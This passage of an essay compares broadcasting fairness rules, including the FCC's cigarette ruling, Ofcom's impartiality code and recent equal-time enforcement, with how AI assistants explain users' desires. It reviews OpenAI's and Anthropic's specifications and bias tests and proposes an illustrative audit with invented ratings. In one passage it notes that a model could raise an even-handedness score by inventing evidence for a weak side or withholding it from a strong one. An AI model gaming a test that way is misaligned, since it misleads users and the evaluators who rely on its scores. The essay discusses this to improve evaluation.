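The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). MTSU's encyclopedia entry *fairness doctrine* recounts that a preacher, Billy James Hargis, had attacked an author on a Pennsylvania station, and the court ruled that the author was entitled to airtime to reply. The court reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so the government may require those who get a licence to let others be heard. But it said it could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

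The scarcity argument does not transfer well to AI assistants, because one company's assistant doesn't use up a frequency that another company needs. The argument from scale for treating desires alike depends instead on how many people hear the same adviser.

### One man's complaint about cigarette commercials

In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, asked the New York station WCBS-TV for free airtime to answer its cigarette commercials. He cited three from a single day. They made no health claims, but he complained that they portrayed smoking as manly, respectable and essential to a full life. The station replied that it had covered the dangers of smoking in several programmes and had recently broadcast five American Cancer Society announcements without charge. It also doubted that the fairness doctrine applied to advertisements.

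The FCC sided with Banzhaf in June 1967 and replied to many objectors that September in *In the Matter of Television Station WCBS-TV, New York, N.Y* (1967). A station that carried cigarette commercials had to give "a significant amount of time" each week to the case against smoking. Banzhaf had wanted roughly as much time as the commercials took, which he estimated at five to ten minutes a day. The FCC refused, partly because it expected a one-to-one ratio to drive cigarette advertising off the air, which Congress had not intended. But it also considered a programme a few times a year too little, because the commercials ran every day.

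The tobacco companies and broadcasters argued that the commercials expressed no view to oppose, since they never mentioned health. The FCC replied that the controversy was over whether smoking is desirable, and that every commercial took a side by showing attractive people enjoying a cigarette.

The case is unusually close to an AI assistant's because the commercials encouraged a desire and the FCC had to decide whether the public needed to hear something against it. The FCC wanted stations to air a reply about the effects of smoking, which gave viewers a reason not to act on the desire. It did not ask stations to explain where the desire came from, or to say that advertising had caused it.

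The objectors also warned that the ruling would spread to cars, fatty food, aspirin, girdles and table salt. The FCC said the ruling applied only to cigarettes because Congress and official reports had found them dangerous, and the danger came from normal use by millions of people. Cars did not qualify because nobody in authority was urging people to stop driving.

In *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FCC's ruling, with one of the three judges dissenting on the main question. The majority worried about giving officials power over particular programmes, because it saw a high risk that their rulings would reflect the regulator's own "tastes, opinions, and value judgments". It approved this ruling because nearly everyone values health, the evidence was compelling, and the FCC had not relied on any scientific expertise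 of its own. The FCC had instead accepted the findings of the Surgeon General's committee, as other government departments and a Senate committee had largely done.

The FCC therefore decided that the danger was well enough established to act on, but it relied on the finding of people better qualified to judge. An assistant's maker could do the same for nicotine. It would have much more trouble with the graduate's calling, because there is no equivalent of a surgeon general's report on why people become monks. The D.C. Circuit mentions a precedent closer to the graduate's case, in which the FCC refused to make stations give atheists time to answer the belief in God implicit in broadcast church services. The FCC said that case was different because it did not involve health.

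### What the anti-smoking messages did

From 1967, stations carried thousands of free anti-smoking announcements, many from the American Cancer Society. In one, William Talman, who played the losing prosecutor in the television series *Perry Mason*, told viewers that he had lung cancer. He died before it aired. Stations typically ran about one announcement for every three or more cigarette commercials.

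Smoking fell by 7% while the messages were on the air, from about 4,280 cigarettes per American adult in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, according to government figures. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had cut consumption by more than 500 cigarettes per person a year, several times as many as advertising added. That is more than the recorded fall, so his estimate implies that consumption would have risen without the messages. Eugene Lewit, Douglas Coate and Michael Grossman (1981) studied a national survey of 12- to 17-year-olds and found that the share who smoked was about 3 percentage points lower during the messages than in the months before.

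These estimates are uncertain because the messages reached the whole country at about the same time, leaving no comparable group that missed them. Cigarette taxes also rose in those years, and newspapers kept reporting on the dangers of smoking. But the estimates all indicate that the messages reduced smoking, and later events fit that conclusion.

Congress banned cigarette commercials from radio and television starting in January 1971. The tobacco companies had offered to withdraw the commercials, and the ban also freed them from anti-smoking replies, which stations no longer had to air once they carried no cigarette commercials. Anti-smoking announcements became much rarer. By 1973 consumption was back up to about 4,150 cigarettes per adult, more than half of the way to its 1967 level. Broadcasters who had lost the advertising sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia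 ruled against them in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). Judge Skelly Wright, who had been in the majority in Banzhaf's case, dissented. He thought Congress had cut off a debate that the opponents of smoking were winning.

The FCC (1970) considered whether, once the ban on cigarette commercials took effect, a station that warned people against smoking would have to let the tobacco companies reply. It decided that stations could treat the health danger as settled. Its chairman had earlier told Congress that the fairness doctrine might sometimes require stations to air the companies' views, and the companies argued in court that this statement bound the FCC. They lost because a controversy can end and the FCC was free to reconsider.

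### Balance across everything the audience hears

The FCC judged balance over a station's regular output, so a single cigarette commercial or Cancer Society announcement could be completely one-sided. The D.C. Circuit also considered whether news reports, school programmes, other media and the warning on the packet had already told people enough about the dangers of smoking, and accepted that they had not. It reasoned that someone who hears a hundred people say yes for each one who says no is badly informed if the evidence favours no. It added that a smoker is a poor listener because "his hearing is dulled by his appetite".

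An assistant could argue the same way. The man who asks about nicotine pouches may have seen dozens of advertisements for them. A reply that dwells on dependence might look slanted by itself but still leave him with a more accurate picture than one that gave both sides equal space. Judging each reply alone would leave his beliefs shaped by the advertisements merely because he saw them first.

The FCC could count the commercials in a station's records, but an assistant rarely knows what someone has heard. The smoker may never have seen an advertisement for pouches, and he may have heard about the harms of nicotine from his teachers, his doctor and his wife. If the assistant leans against pouches to make up for marketing, it will correct the beliefs of a smoker who has heard only the marketing. But it will mislead one who has heard only the warnings, and he might go on smoking cigarettes because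 he thinks pouches are just as bad.

Unlike most assistants, the station had also taken money to promote cigarettes, and the FCC based the station's duty on that fact. An assistant that has advertised nothing has no such duty, although one whose maker sold advertising space beside its answers might.

People also understood that an announcement by a dying actor was not a neutral assessment of tobacco. Someone who asks an assistant whether to try pouches expects a neutral assessment, so if the reply deliberately favors one side, he will think the evidence does too. This is Simion's point about the ordinary rules of conversation, and it applies even if every sentence in the reply is true.

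Offsetting would also be hard to limit. The FCC restricted its ruling to one product after some effort, and still had to explain why the ruling did not apply to salt. An assistant that set out to correct one-sided influences would find them behind nearly every desire. The carpenter heard a hundred yeses about the monastery for each no, and the student has probably heard more praise of wealth than criticism of it. Someone would have to decide which of these influences needed offsetting, and could easily choose according to their own opinions about religion and money.

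An assistant can keep most of the benefit with a more modest practice. It can add important facts that marketing tends to leave out, such as that nicotine causes dependence, and describe the evidence as it would to anyone. It can also ask the smoker what he has already heard about pouches. If an advertisement has led him to believe they are harmless, the assistant can devote more of its reply to correcting that error, without overstating the danger. If he believes they are as dangerous as cigarettes, it can devote more of its reply to comparing the two.

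### Whether the doctrine discouraged coverage

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine was leading stations to avoid controversy, the opposite of its intended effect. A station that broadcast a programme about a local dispute risked a complaint, legal fees and an obligation to give away airtime. It risked almost nothing by ignoring the dispute, because the FCC rarely enforced the duty to cover important issues.

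The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine two years later in a case that was also about advertisements. A station in Syracuse, New York, had run commercials calling a nuclear power plant a sound investment, and in 1984 the FCC found that the station had given opponents too little time. A court then told the FCC to consider the station's argument that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and in August 1987 the FCC agreed with the station. Congress had voted earlier that year to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

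The 1985 finding rested largely on broadcasters' accounts of programmes they had dropped or softened. Supporters of the doctrine objected that broadcasters wanted the rule repealed and so had a motive to blame it. The chairman of the FCC had also opposed the doctrine before the inquiry began. The accounts may still have been true, but they are weak evidence of how common such decisions were, and they can't show how much coverage the doctrine had produced by giving critics a way to get on the air.

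Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa looked for better evidence in a 1997 study of radio formats and found that news and talk grew quickly after 1987, especially on AM, as one would expect if the doctrine had been holding it back. Other changes could also explain the growth. Music listeners had been leaving AM for the better sound of FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. The growth also doesn't show that talk became fairer, because a station that broadcasts one point of view all day adds to the volume of discussion without doing what the doctrine's second duty required.

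The incentive the FCC described is plausible, though its size is unknown, and an assistant's maker could create the same one. Suppose a company penalises every reply that debunks a desire without defending it at equal length, but never penalises a reply for leaving out something the person needed. The safest reply to the smoker would then be a list of shops with no comment on the desire. To avoid this, a company would have to check for slant and also for harmful omissions, the half of the doctrine that the FCC neglected.

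### What "due" means in British broadcasting

British broadcasters still have a duty of "due impartiality". The regulator, Ofcom, defines "due" in its broadcasting code as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme", and adds that broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or represent every argument. The BBC's editorial guidelines similarly ask for impartiality that is "adequate and appropriate to the output", and say that a minority view need not get the same weight as a consensus. A 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, had criticised science coverage that gave fringe opinions too much room.

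Ofcom lets a broadcaster achieve impartiality on politics and current public policy over a series of linked programmes. This resembles the American practice of judging a station's output as a whole, but is narrower. A channel can't excuse a one-sided series by saying viewers hear the other side elsewhere.

The word "due" makes false balance easier to avoid, but someone still has to decide what is due. Ofcom had to decide this after Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle* in March 2007. The documentary argued that human activity was not the main cause of global warming, and 265 people complained. In July 2008, Ofcom issued a decision that judged the programme in two parts. The last part attacked policies that the programme said would deny electricity to poor countries. Ofcom ruled that this part dealt with a matter of current public policy, and that Channel 4 had broken the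 rules by presenting only one side.

Ofcom held that the impartiality rules did not apply to the earlier parts of the programme, on the science. The rules covered only matters of political controversy and current policy, and in Ofcom's view the human contribution to warming was essentially settled by 2007. The rules therefore did not limit how one-sided the programme could be on the question where the evidence was strongest. Ofcom also had rules against misleading viewers, but they applied only where this caused or could cause harm, and Ofcom did not think the programme met that test. It did find that the programme had treated some scientists unfairly.

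The reason for this seemingly perverse outcome is that a rule requiring several views is useful for open questions. A regulator that applied it to a settled question would have to order broadcasters to supply the false balance that Boykoff and Boykoff complained of. Settled questions need a rule about accuracy, but Ofcom's code requires "due accuracy" only of news. Ofcom used that rule in 2018 against the BBC's *Today* programme, after the former chancellor Nigel Lawson said on air that world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade and the presenter did not correct him.

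An assistant needs both rules for the same reason. Once its maker has classified nicotine dependence as settled, the assistant doesn't have to present the opposite view, but it still has to be accurate about how much dependence explains. Otherwise it could treat a claim such as "your wish for pouches is just addiction" as settled, when that goes well beyond what researchers have established. It also helps to separate the settled part of a question, such as whether nicotine causes dependence, from the unsettled part, such as whether this smoker should mind being dependent, as Ofcom did with the documentary.

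### How officials can use a fairness rule selectively

Officials who can demand fairness can also choose whom to accuse of unfairness. *Back to Muzak?* (Gattuso, 2007), a conservative critique of the fairness doctrine, quotes Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, who said that Democrats had used the doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until controversy became too expensive for them. It also quotes President Nixon's private threat in 1972 of "damnable, damnable problems" for the *Washington Post* over its Watergate reporting. Nixon had the licences of the newspaper's television stations in mind.

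The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987 but kept the equal time rule and a policy against *news distortion*, the deliberate falsifying of news. In January 2025 its new chairman, Brendan Carr, appointed by President Trump, revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC that his predecessor had just dismissed. The CBS complaint alleged news distortion in the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. The FCC did not revive a challenge to a Fox station's licence that his predecessor had dismissed at the same time. The Fox case was a different kind of proceeding, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

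Since 1984 the FCC had exempted many talk shows from the equal-time rule as news interviews, including *The Tonight Show*, Howard Stern's radio show and, in 2002, the ABC daytime programme *The View*. According to Reason, a show qualified if it was regularly scheduled and its producers controlled its content and chose guests for their news value. On 21 January 2026 the FCC issued a notice saying that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime television talk show would qualify, and that a programme "motivated by partisan purposes" would not.

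The notice did not mention talk radio, where conservative hosts are prominent. NewscastStudio's *FCC’s selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026) argues that the same legal standard applies to radio and television, and that radio hosts interview candidates too. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) reports that Carr soon acknowledged a formal investigation of *The View*, whose panellists often criticise Trump.

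Carr can fairly ask whether a programme that mixes celebrity gossip with interviews is news, and the FCC presented its notice as protecting candidates of every party. Jacobson (2026) reported in *Carr’s FCC ABCs* that when ABC asked viewers for support, Carr answered that the FCC would "follow the facts and the law". But if talk shows in general no longer qualified for the exemption, the FCC would have reason to examine radio too.

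The investigation affected the programme before the FCC had decided anything. *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) found that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. In a July filing, ABC told the FCC that the government may not "sit in an editor's chair" (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). The 1985 finding had predicted this kind of silence, although here the broadcaster may have feared the regulator's hostility more than the rule.

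The FCC had ordered eight ABC stations to apply early to renew their licences. On 25 November 2026 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the early review. Holmes, in *Judge Deals Blow to FCC’s Push for Early Renewal*, reports that AliKhan found a "campaign of retaliation" and said it was not a close case. Her order is preliminary, and the FCC called it wrong on the facts and the law. She also declined to ban all informal threats, because she thought ABC's proposed wording was too vague to enforce.

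A regulator that enforces a rule selectively can give a respectable reason for each decision, so the selectivity shows only when someone compares the programmes it pursued with similar ones it left alone. The old test for talk shows made that comparison fairly easy, because outsiders could check most of the criteria against a programme's schedule and guests. A test of partisan motive is much harder to check, and officials may be quicker to find bad motives in their critics. The American government's neutrality rules for the AI systems it buys carry similar risks.

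A company that decides which explanations of desire are settled can be selective even if no government is involved, and it may not notice. It could reduce that risk somewhat by following the example of the cigarette ruling, in which the FCC relied on outside experts for the science, published its criteria, said which products failed them, and had to defend the result in court. If the company published a list of the causal claims its assistant volunteers, with the evidence required for each, a critic could ask why the list includes nicotine but not gambling.

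## How AI developers define even-handedness, and a test for desires

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents on how their assistants should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" of principles, while OpenAI maintains a detailed specification. Both companies ask their assistants to be even-handed, but the passages that do so don't mention explanations of where a person's desires come from. Readers therefore have to use rules written mostly with politics in mind to work out how an assistant should treat the smoker and the graduate.

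### OpenAI's Model Spec

The passages described here come from the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter to a student who asks, "Why has advertising made me so greedy?"

In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) forbids the assistant to steer people in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering can include manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising some viewpoints while omitting others. An assistant would break this rule if it brought up marketing with the smoker because it disliked tobacco, and kept quiet about the origins of the mother's wish because it liked large families. It is less clear whether the rule covers an assistant that does the same out of habit,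 having learned from its users which desires seem to need explaining, because its answers would be slanted but it would arguably have no agenda.

OpenAI also tells the assistant to vary its approach with the kind of question. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as a liking for anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the person's preference. On moral questions, it should usually give context without taking a side, though it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

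These distinctions suit debunking explanations fairly well, because they mix a causal claim with a verdict and advice. How nicotine affects the brain is a factual question, but whether a smoker should mind depending on it is closer to a question of taste or morality. When the smoker just asks, "Should I try pouches?", the assistant has to separate these parts.

The Model Spec's sample exchanges address desires more directly than its rules do. In one, a user asks whether it is okay to like reading erotica with their wife, and the approved reply is a friendly yes. OpenAI labels another reply judgmental because it tells the user to consider how such interests align with their values. Relying on a person's own standards to judge a desire therefore carries a risk, because asking whether they endorse the desire can itself express disapproval, especially if the assistant asks only about desires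 it treats as odd.

In another exchange, a user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant asks when the user's feelings started to change and what was happening at the time. These questions help the user look for the cause of the change without suggesting one, much like the open question an assistant could ask the carpenter.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while the rejected reply first asks the user to think about the ethics. It is hard to see why an assistant that follows this example should lecture someone who wants to use tobacco.

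But telling the smoker that nicotine causes dependence isn't lecturing. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth. An assistant can therefore fail the smoker by leaving out the dependence as well as by moralising.

Objectivity is a default that users can explicitly override. The student could ask for the harshest possible account of her ambition, and the assistant could give it to her, but it shouldn't guess from her gloomy tone that she wants one. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also override the default. OpenAI gives the example of a company that has the assistant argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same rule, the maker of an app for quitting smoking could have its assistant debunk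 every craving. OpenAI has promised not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

### Claude's constitution

In the current version of Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political subjects, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic also asks Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) had used almost the same words two months earlier.

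The word "or" means that Claude should present more than one view when either kind of consensus is missing. Researchers agree that nicotine causes dependence, so Claude doesn't need to present a second view of that, but it should present more than one view of how bad it is to depend on a drug that does a person little other harm, because people disagree about that. Both kinds of consensus are missing in the monastery example, since anthropologists disagree about why celibacy exists and people disagree about whether a life of prayer is a good one.

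Other parts of the constitution apply more directly to desires, although Anthropic did not write them for that purpose. Claude should volunteer information if it reasonably concludes the person would want it. It should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning, partly because it talks to so many people that a small nudge could have a large effect on society. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. These passages are close to the view that a person's own standards should decide, since what Claude volunteers depends on what the person would want to know.

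Anthropic has also trained its models to have particular character traits, and one that it has used since early 2024 favours treating all desires alike. The trait, written in the first person, is that on topics that might involve bias, "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". The model should offer objective data and not try to guide anyone's personal development. Taken literally, this would stop Claude from volunteering a debunking explanation to the smoker or the graduate. A literal reading may be unfair, because Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

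### When acceptance and evidence disagree

In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to give each significant view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A view's acceptance usually matches the evidence for it, as it does for the view that nicotine causes dependence.

How widely an explanation is accepted can also differ from how well the evidence supports it. Many people believe that a craving for a particular food means the body lacks some nutrient, so that a woman who wants chocolate every evening must need magnesium. This vindicating explanation is poorly supported. There is good evidence that people can want a drug more and more without enjoying it more, but most smokers have probably never heard of this finding. If the assistant divided its reply according to how widely each explanation is accepted, it would say more about magnesium than the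 evidence warrants and too little about the difference between wanting and liking.

OpenAI doesn't say in this passage how to combine the two measures, or whose acceptance counts. If it means acceptance by relevant experts, the chocolate example is easy, because nutritionists don't generally accept the magnesium explanation. But psychiatrists were wrong about gay people in 1972, and an assistant that gave expert acceptance some weight would have repeated part of their error even if it had judged the studies correctly.

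Anthropic's word, "consensus", also refers to acceptance. But elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. That would have helped in 1972, but an assistant that overrules experts whenever the evidence seems weak to it will sometimes misread the evidence, and it will make the same mistake with everyone who asks.

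In practice, for most desires, an AI should treat how widely a view is accepted as a clue to the evidence for it, not as a separate reason to give it attention. If most pharmacologists believe something about nicotine, they have probably read studies that support it. Popular belief about why students want to be rich is a much weaker clue, because few of the people who hold it have looked into the question.

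### The American government's order

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality: a model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

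In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put the principles into contracts. An agency should get basic documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and the seller should give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

The order applies to what agencies buy, so it doesn't regulate what ChatGPT tells a smoker at home. A company may still prefer to train one model for all its customers. The truth-seeking principle would support telling the smoker about dependence, and the neutrality principle doesn't forbid it, since nicotine's effects are hardly a partisan matter.

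The neutrality principle would be harder to apply to explanations of religious vocations or large families, which many Americans associate with one side of politics. An official who disliked an answer about either could call it ideological. Trump's order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma and gives no example from the right. Officials may still enforce the order against both sides, but the American broadcasting rules show how easily officials can apply a general duty of fairness selectively.

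### How Anthropic grades pairs of replies

Both companies also run tests, because a written rule doesn't show how a model behaves. Anthropic's method, called *paired prompts*, compares a model's replies to requests for the same kind of help from two opposing political positions, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The November 2025 version had 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about research.

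A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies on three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, measures whether the model responded helpfully to both requests, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two criteria are whether a reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses to help.

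The scores for even-handedness were as follows:

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

The comparison between companies is imperfect because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which it had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the scores. The scores are also for models from 2025, and OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

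Another concern is that a Claude model graded Claude models, which could bias the results. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on much the same text could agree because they make the same mistakes.

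On the second criterion, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore be very even-handed in Anthropic's sense even if most of its replies are one-sided, as long as it is equally one-sided for everyone. That is reasonable when people have asked for persuasive essays, but it would be less reassuring in advice about desires, where someone who gets a one-sided reply will never see the one that argues the other side.

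### How OpenAI grades single replies

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. A model then grades each reply on five axes of bias:

- **User invalidation:** the reply dismisses the user's viewpoint.
- **User escalation:** it amplifies the user's political stance.
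- **Personal political expression:** it presents political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it emphasises one side where several legitimate perspectives exist.
- **Political refusals:** it declines to engage without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of those replies concerned topics such as recipes and computer code, where political bias would be rare anyway.

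Several of these axes would be useful for assessing how an assistant talks about desires. An assistant invalidates the smoker if it tells him his wish for pouches is just addiction, and it escalates the student's ambition if it tells her she was born to be rich. Asymmetric coverage comes closest to the problem of explaining some desires and not others. But an auditor who grades one reply at a time can't see that the assistant explained the smoker's desire but not the mother's.

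OpenAI has since tested its models on the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points. A model grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the more recent GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

These figures combine objectivity with everything else OpenAI wants, including good writing and obedience to instructions, so a model could pass 87% of the time and still be slanted about desires. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people ask such questions.

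### When the two sides differ in evidence

Under Anthropic's main criterion, a model scores better when it offers similarly strong evidence to both sides. That is sensible for many political questions, where each side has respectable arguments and the disagreement is largely about values, but not when one side has most of the evidence. Suppose an auditor asked a model for research supporting the claim that vaccines cause autism, and then for research supporting the claim that they don't. An accurate model would have very little to offer in the first reply and a great deal in the second, and it would score worse for the difference.

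A model could score higher on this pair by inventing support for the weak side or by withholding support for the strong one. Anthropic doesn't want either, and separately asks Claude to be accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy. This problem could occur in Anthropic's own test, which includes requests to evaluate the evidence for a position. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

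OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage avoids this problem because it applies only where there are several legitimate perspectives. But the grading model has to decide which perspectives are legitimate. If it classifies only one view of monasteries as legitimate, it won't detect that a reply has left out the others.

Pairs of desires have the same problem. An auditor could pair the smoker with the graduate and find that the assistant gave the smoker a long account of dependence and the graduate no explanation. The difference might come from the evidence or from the assistant's low opinion of smoking, and the auditor needs to measure both to tell which.

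### A test that separates evidence from approval

The following test is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It measures three things about each desire, all on a scale from 0 to 10:

- *E* is the strength of the evidence for a debunking explanation, as judged by raters who haven't seen the assistant's reply.
- *A* is how far a second group of raters approves of the desire.
- *D* is how strongly the assistant's reply debunks the desire, as judged by a third group.

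The auditor then looks for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make this equation fit the ratings as closely as possible:

*D* = *a* + *bE* + *cA*

*a* is the starting level of debunking. *b* is how much more the assistant debunks a desire when the evidence is one point stronger and approval stays the same. *c* is how much the debunking changes when approval rises by one point and the evidence stays the same.

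An assistant that applies an equal standard should have a *b* above zero and a *c* close to zero, since it responds to evidence and ignores approval. An assistant that gives equal treatment should have both close to zero, because it debunks every desire to the same degree. If *c* is clearly below zero, the assistant is slanted against desires that people disapprove of.

Here are invented ratings for the four desires, with the replies of three imaginary assistants:

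| Desire | *E* | *A* | *D*, equal standard | *D*, equal treatment | *D*, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine pouches | 9 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| A third child | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Entering a monastery | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Great wealth | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All three assistants debunk by the same amount on average, 4 points, so an auditor who looked only at the average would think them equally sceptical. Fitting the equation by the usual method, which makes the squared errors as small as possible, gives these results:

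- Equal standard: *D* = 0.52 + 0.81*E* + 0.05*A*
- Equal treatment: *D* = 4
- Slanted: *D* = 7.26 + 0.40*E* − 0.98*A*

For the smoker, the slanted assistant's equation gives 7.26 + 0.40 × 9 − 0.98 × 2, or about 8.9, close to the 9 in the table. Its *c* of −0.98 means that if the evidence against two desires were equally good, the assistant would debunk the less popular one by about one extra point for each point of difference in approval. The slant is also visible in the middle rows, where the evidence for explaining the mother's wish is better than the evidence for explaining the graduate's, but the assistant debunks the graduate's much more.

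The auditor needs both evidence (*E*) and approval (*A*). If the auditor leaves out approval, the fitted slope on evidence is 0.79 for the fair assistant and 0.82 for the slanted one, so the slanted assistant appears to follow the evidence slightly more closely. This happens because people in the example disapprove most of the desire with the strongest evidence against it. If the auditor leaves out evidence, the fair assistant's debunking falls by 0.6 points for each extra point of approval, which looks like prejudice. An auditor who compares only popular and unpopular desires, as a simple paired test would, could mistake an assistant's accuracy about nicotine for bias.

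The equal-treatment assistant has no slant against unpopular desires, but it debunks the student's ambition by 4 points when the evidence supports only 1. An assistant that never volunteered an explanation would also have a *b* and *c* of zero, but its *D* would always be 0.

### Limits of the test

Four desires are far too few to test the equation, because an equation with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any four points fairly well. A test would need hundreds of desires, each worded several ways.

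The test would also need desires that weaken the correlation between evidence about a desire's cause and people's approval of the desire. In the invented data, that correlation is about −0.58. At −1, approval would always fall in step as evidence rose, and no amount of data could show which of them the assistant was responding to. Auditors could add desires that most people approve of and whose cause is well supported by evidence, such as wanting a morning coffee when caffeine causes dependence. They could also add desires that many people dislike but nobody can explain well, such as wanting to hunt lions.

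The ratings of evidence are the weakest part of the test. If raters who dislike monasteries also find the inheritance theory convincing, they will give the graduate's desire a high *E*. An assistant with the same prejudice will then seem to be following the evidence, and its slant will be counted as part of *b*. The auditor can reduce this risk by using raters who know the research but disagree about religion, money and family. If devout and secular raters give the monastery explanation similar scores for evidence, their opinions of monks probably haven't affected the scores much. But even perfect raters can judge only the studies that exist, and researchers have studied some desires far more than others.

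The equation also doesn't account for whether the person asked for an explanation. Explaining addiction to a smoker who asks why he can't stop is quite different from explaining it to someone who asks which shop sells pouches. For each desire, an auditor could write one request for practical help, one question about where the desire came from, and one message in which the person wishes the desire would go away. Fitting the equation separately to each type of message would show whether an assistant debunks unpopular desires only when nobody has asked it to.

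This would also help to identify an assistant that uses the person's own standards to decide whether to explain a desire. In real conversations, such an assistant might seem to follow the evidence, since smokers disown their desires more often than graduates disown a vocation. With requests written for the test, it would explain a desire that the person disowned and wait when the person was content, even if the evidence was the same.

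Finally, *D* measures how strongly a reply debunks a desire, not whether the reply is true. Two assistants could both score 8 for the smoker, one by accurately describing dependence and the other by inventing a childhood trauma. It also doesn't measure flattery. An assistant that tells the mother her wish comes from a naturally loving heart vindicates the wish without evidence, and auditors would need a separate score to detect this.

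### What each position would say to the smoker and the graduate

Suppose the man who smokes asks whether he should try nicotine pouches, and the graduate asks which monasteries take novices. The replies below follow the better version of equal treatment, in which the assistant doesn't explain where anyone's desires come from unless asked.

| Position | To the smoker | To the graduate |
|---|---|---|
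| Treat all desires alike | "If you switch completely, pouches may expose you to far fewer harmful chemicals than cigarettes do. They still contain nicotine, which causes dependence, so quitting altogether would be better for you. People who go on smoking as well lose much of the benefit." | "Here are the communities near you that take novices. Many will invite you to stay for a few days before you apply, and final vows usually come several years after you enter." |
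| Follow the evidence | The same facts, and then: "Some of the pull you feel is probably the nicotine. A strong craving doesn't mean you'll enjoy the next dose much, and it will probably be strongest in places where you usually smoke. Cravings do pass, and many people as dependent as you have stopped." | The same list and practical advice, with nothing about where his wish came from. |
| Let the person's own standards decide | The same facts, and then: "Is it mainly the smoke you want to get away from, or do you mind needing nicotine at all? If you mind needing it, I can explain what keeps the cravings going and help you compare ways to quit." | The same list and practical advice, and perhaps: "What drew you to this?" |

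The graduate would hardly notice which position his assistant had taken. The smoker might, but he would learn the main facts about pouches from any of the three replies.

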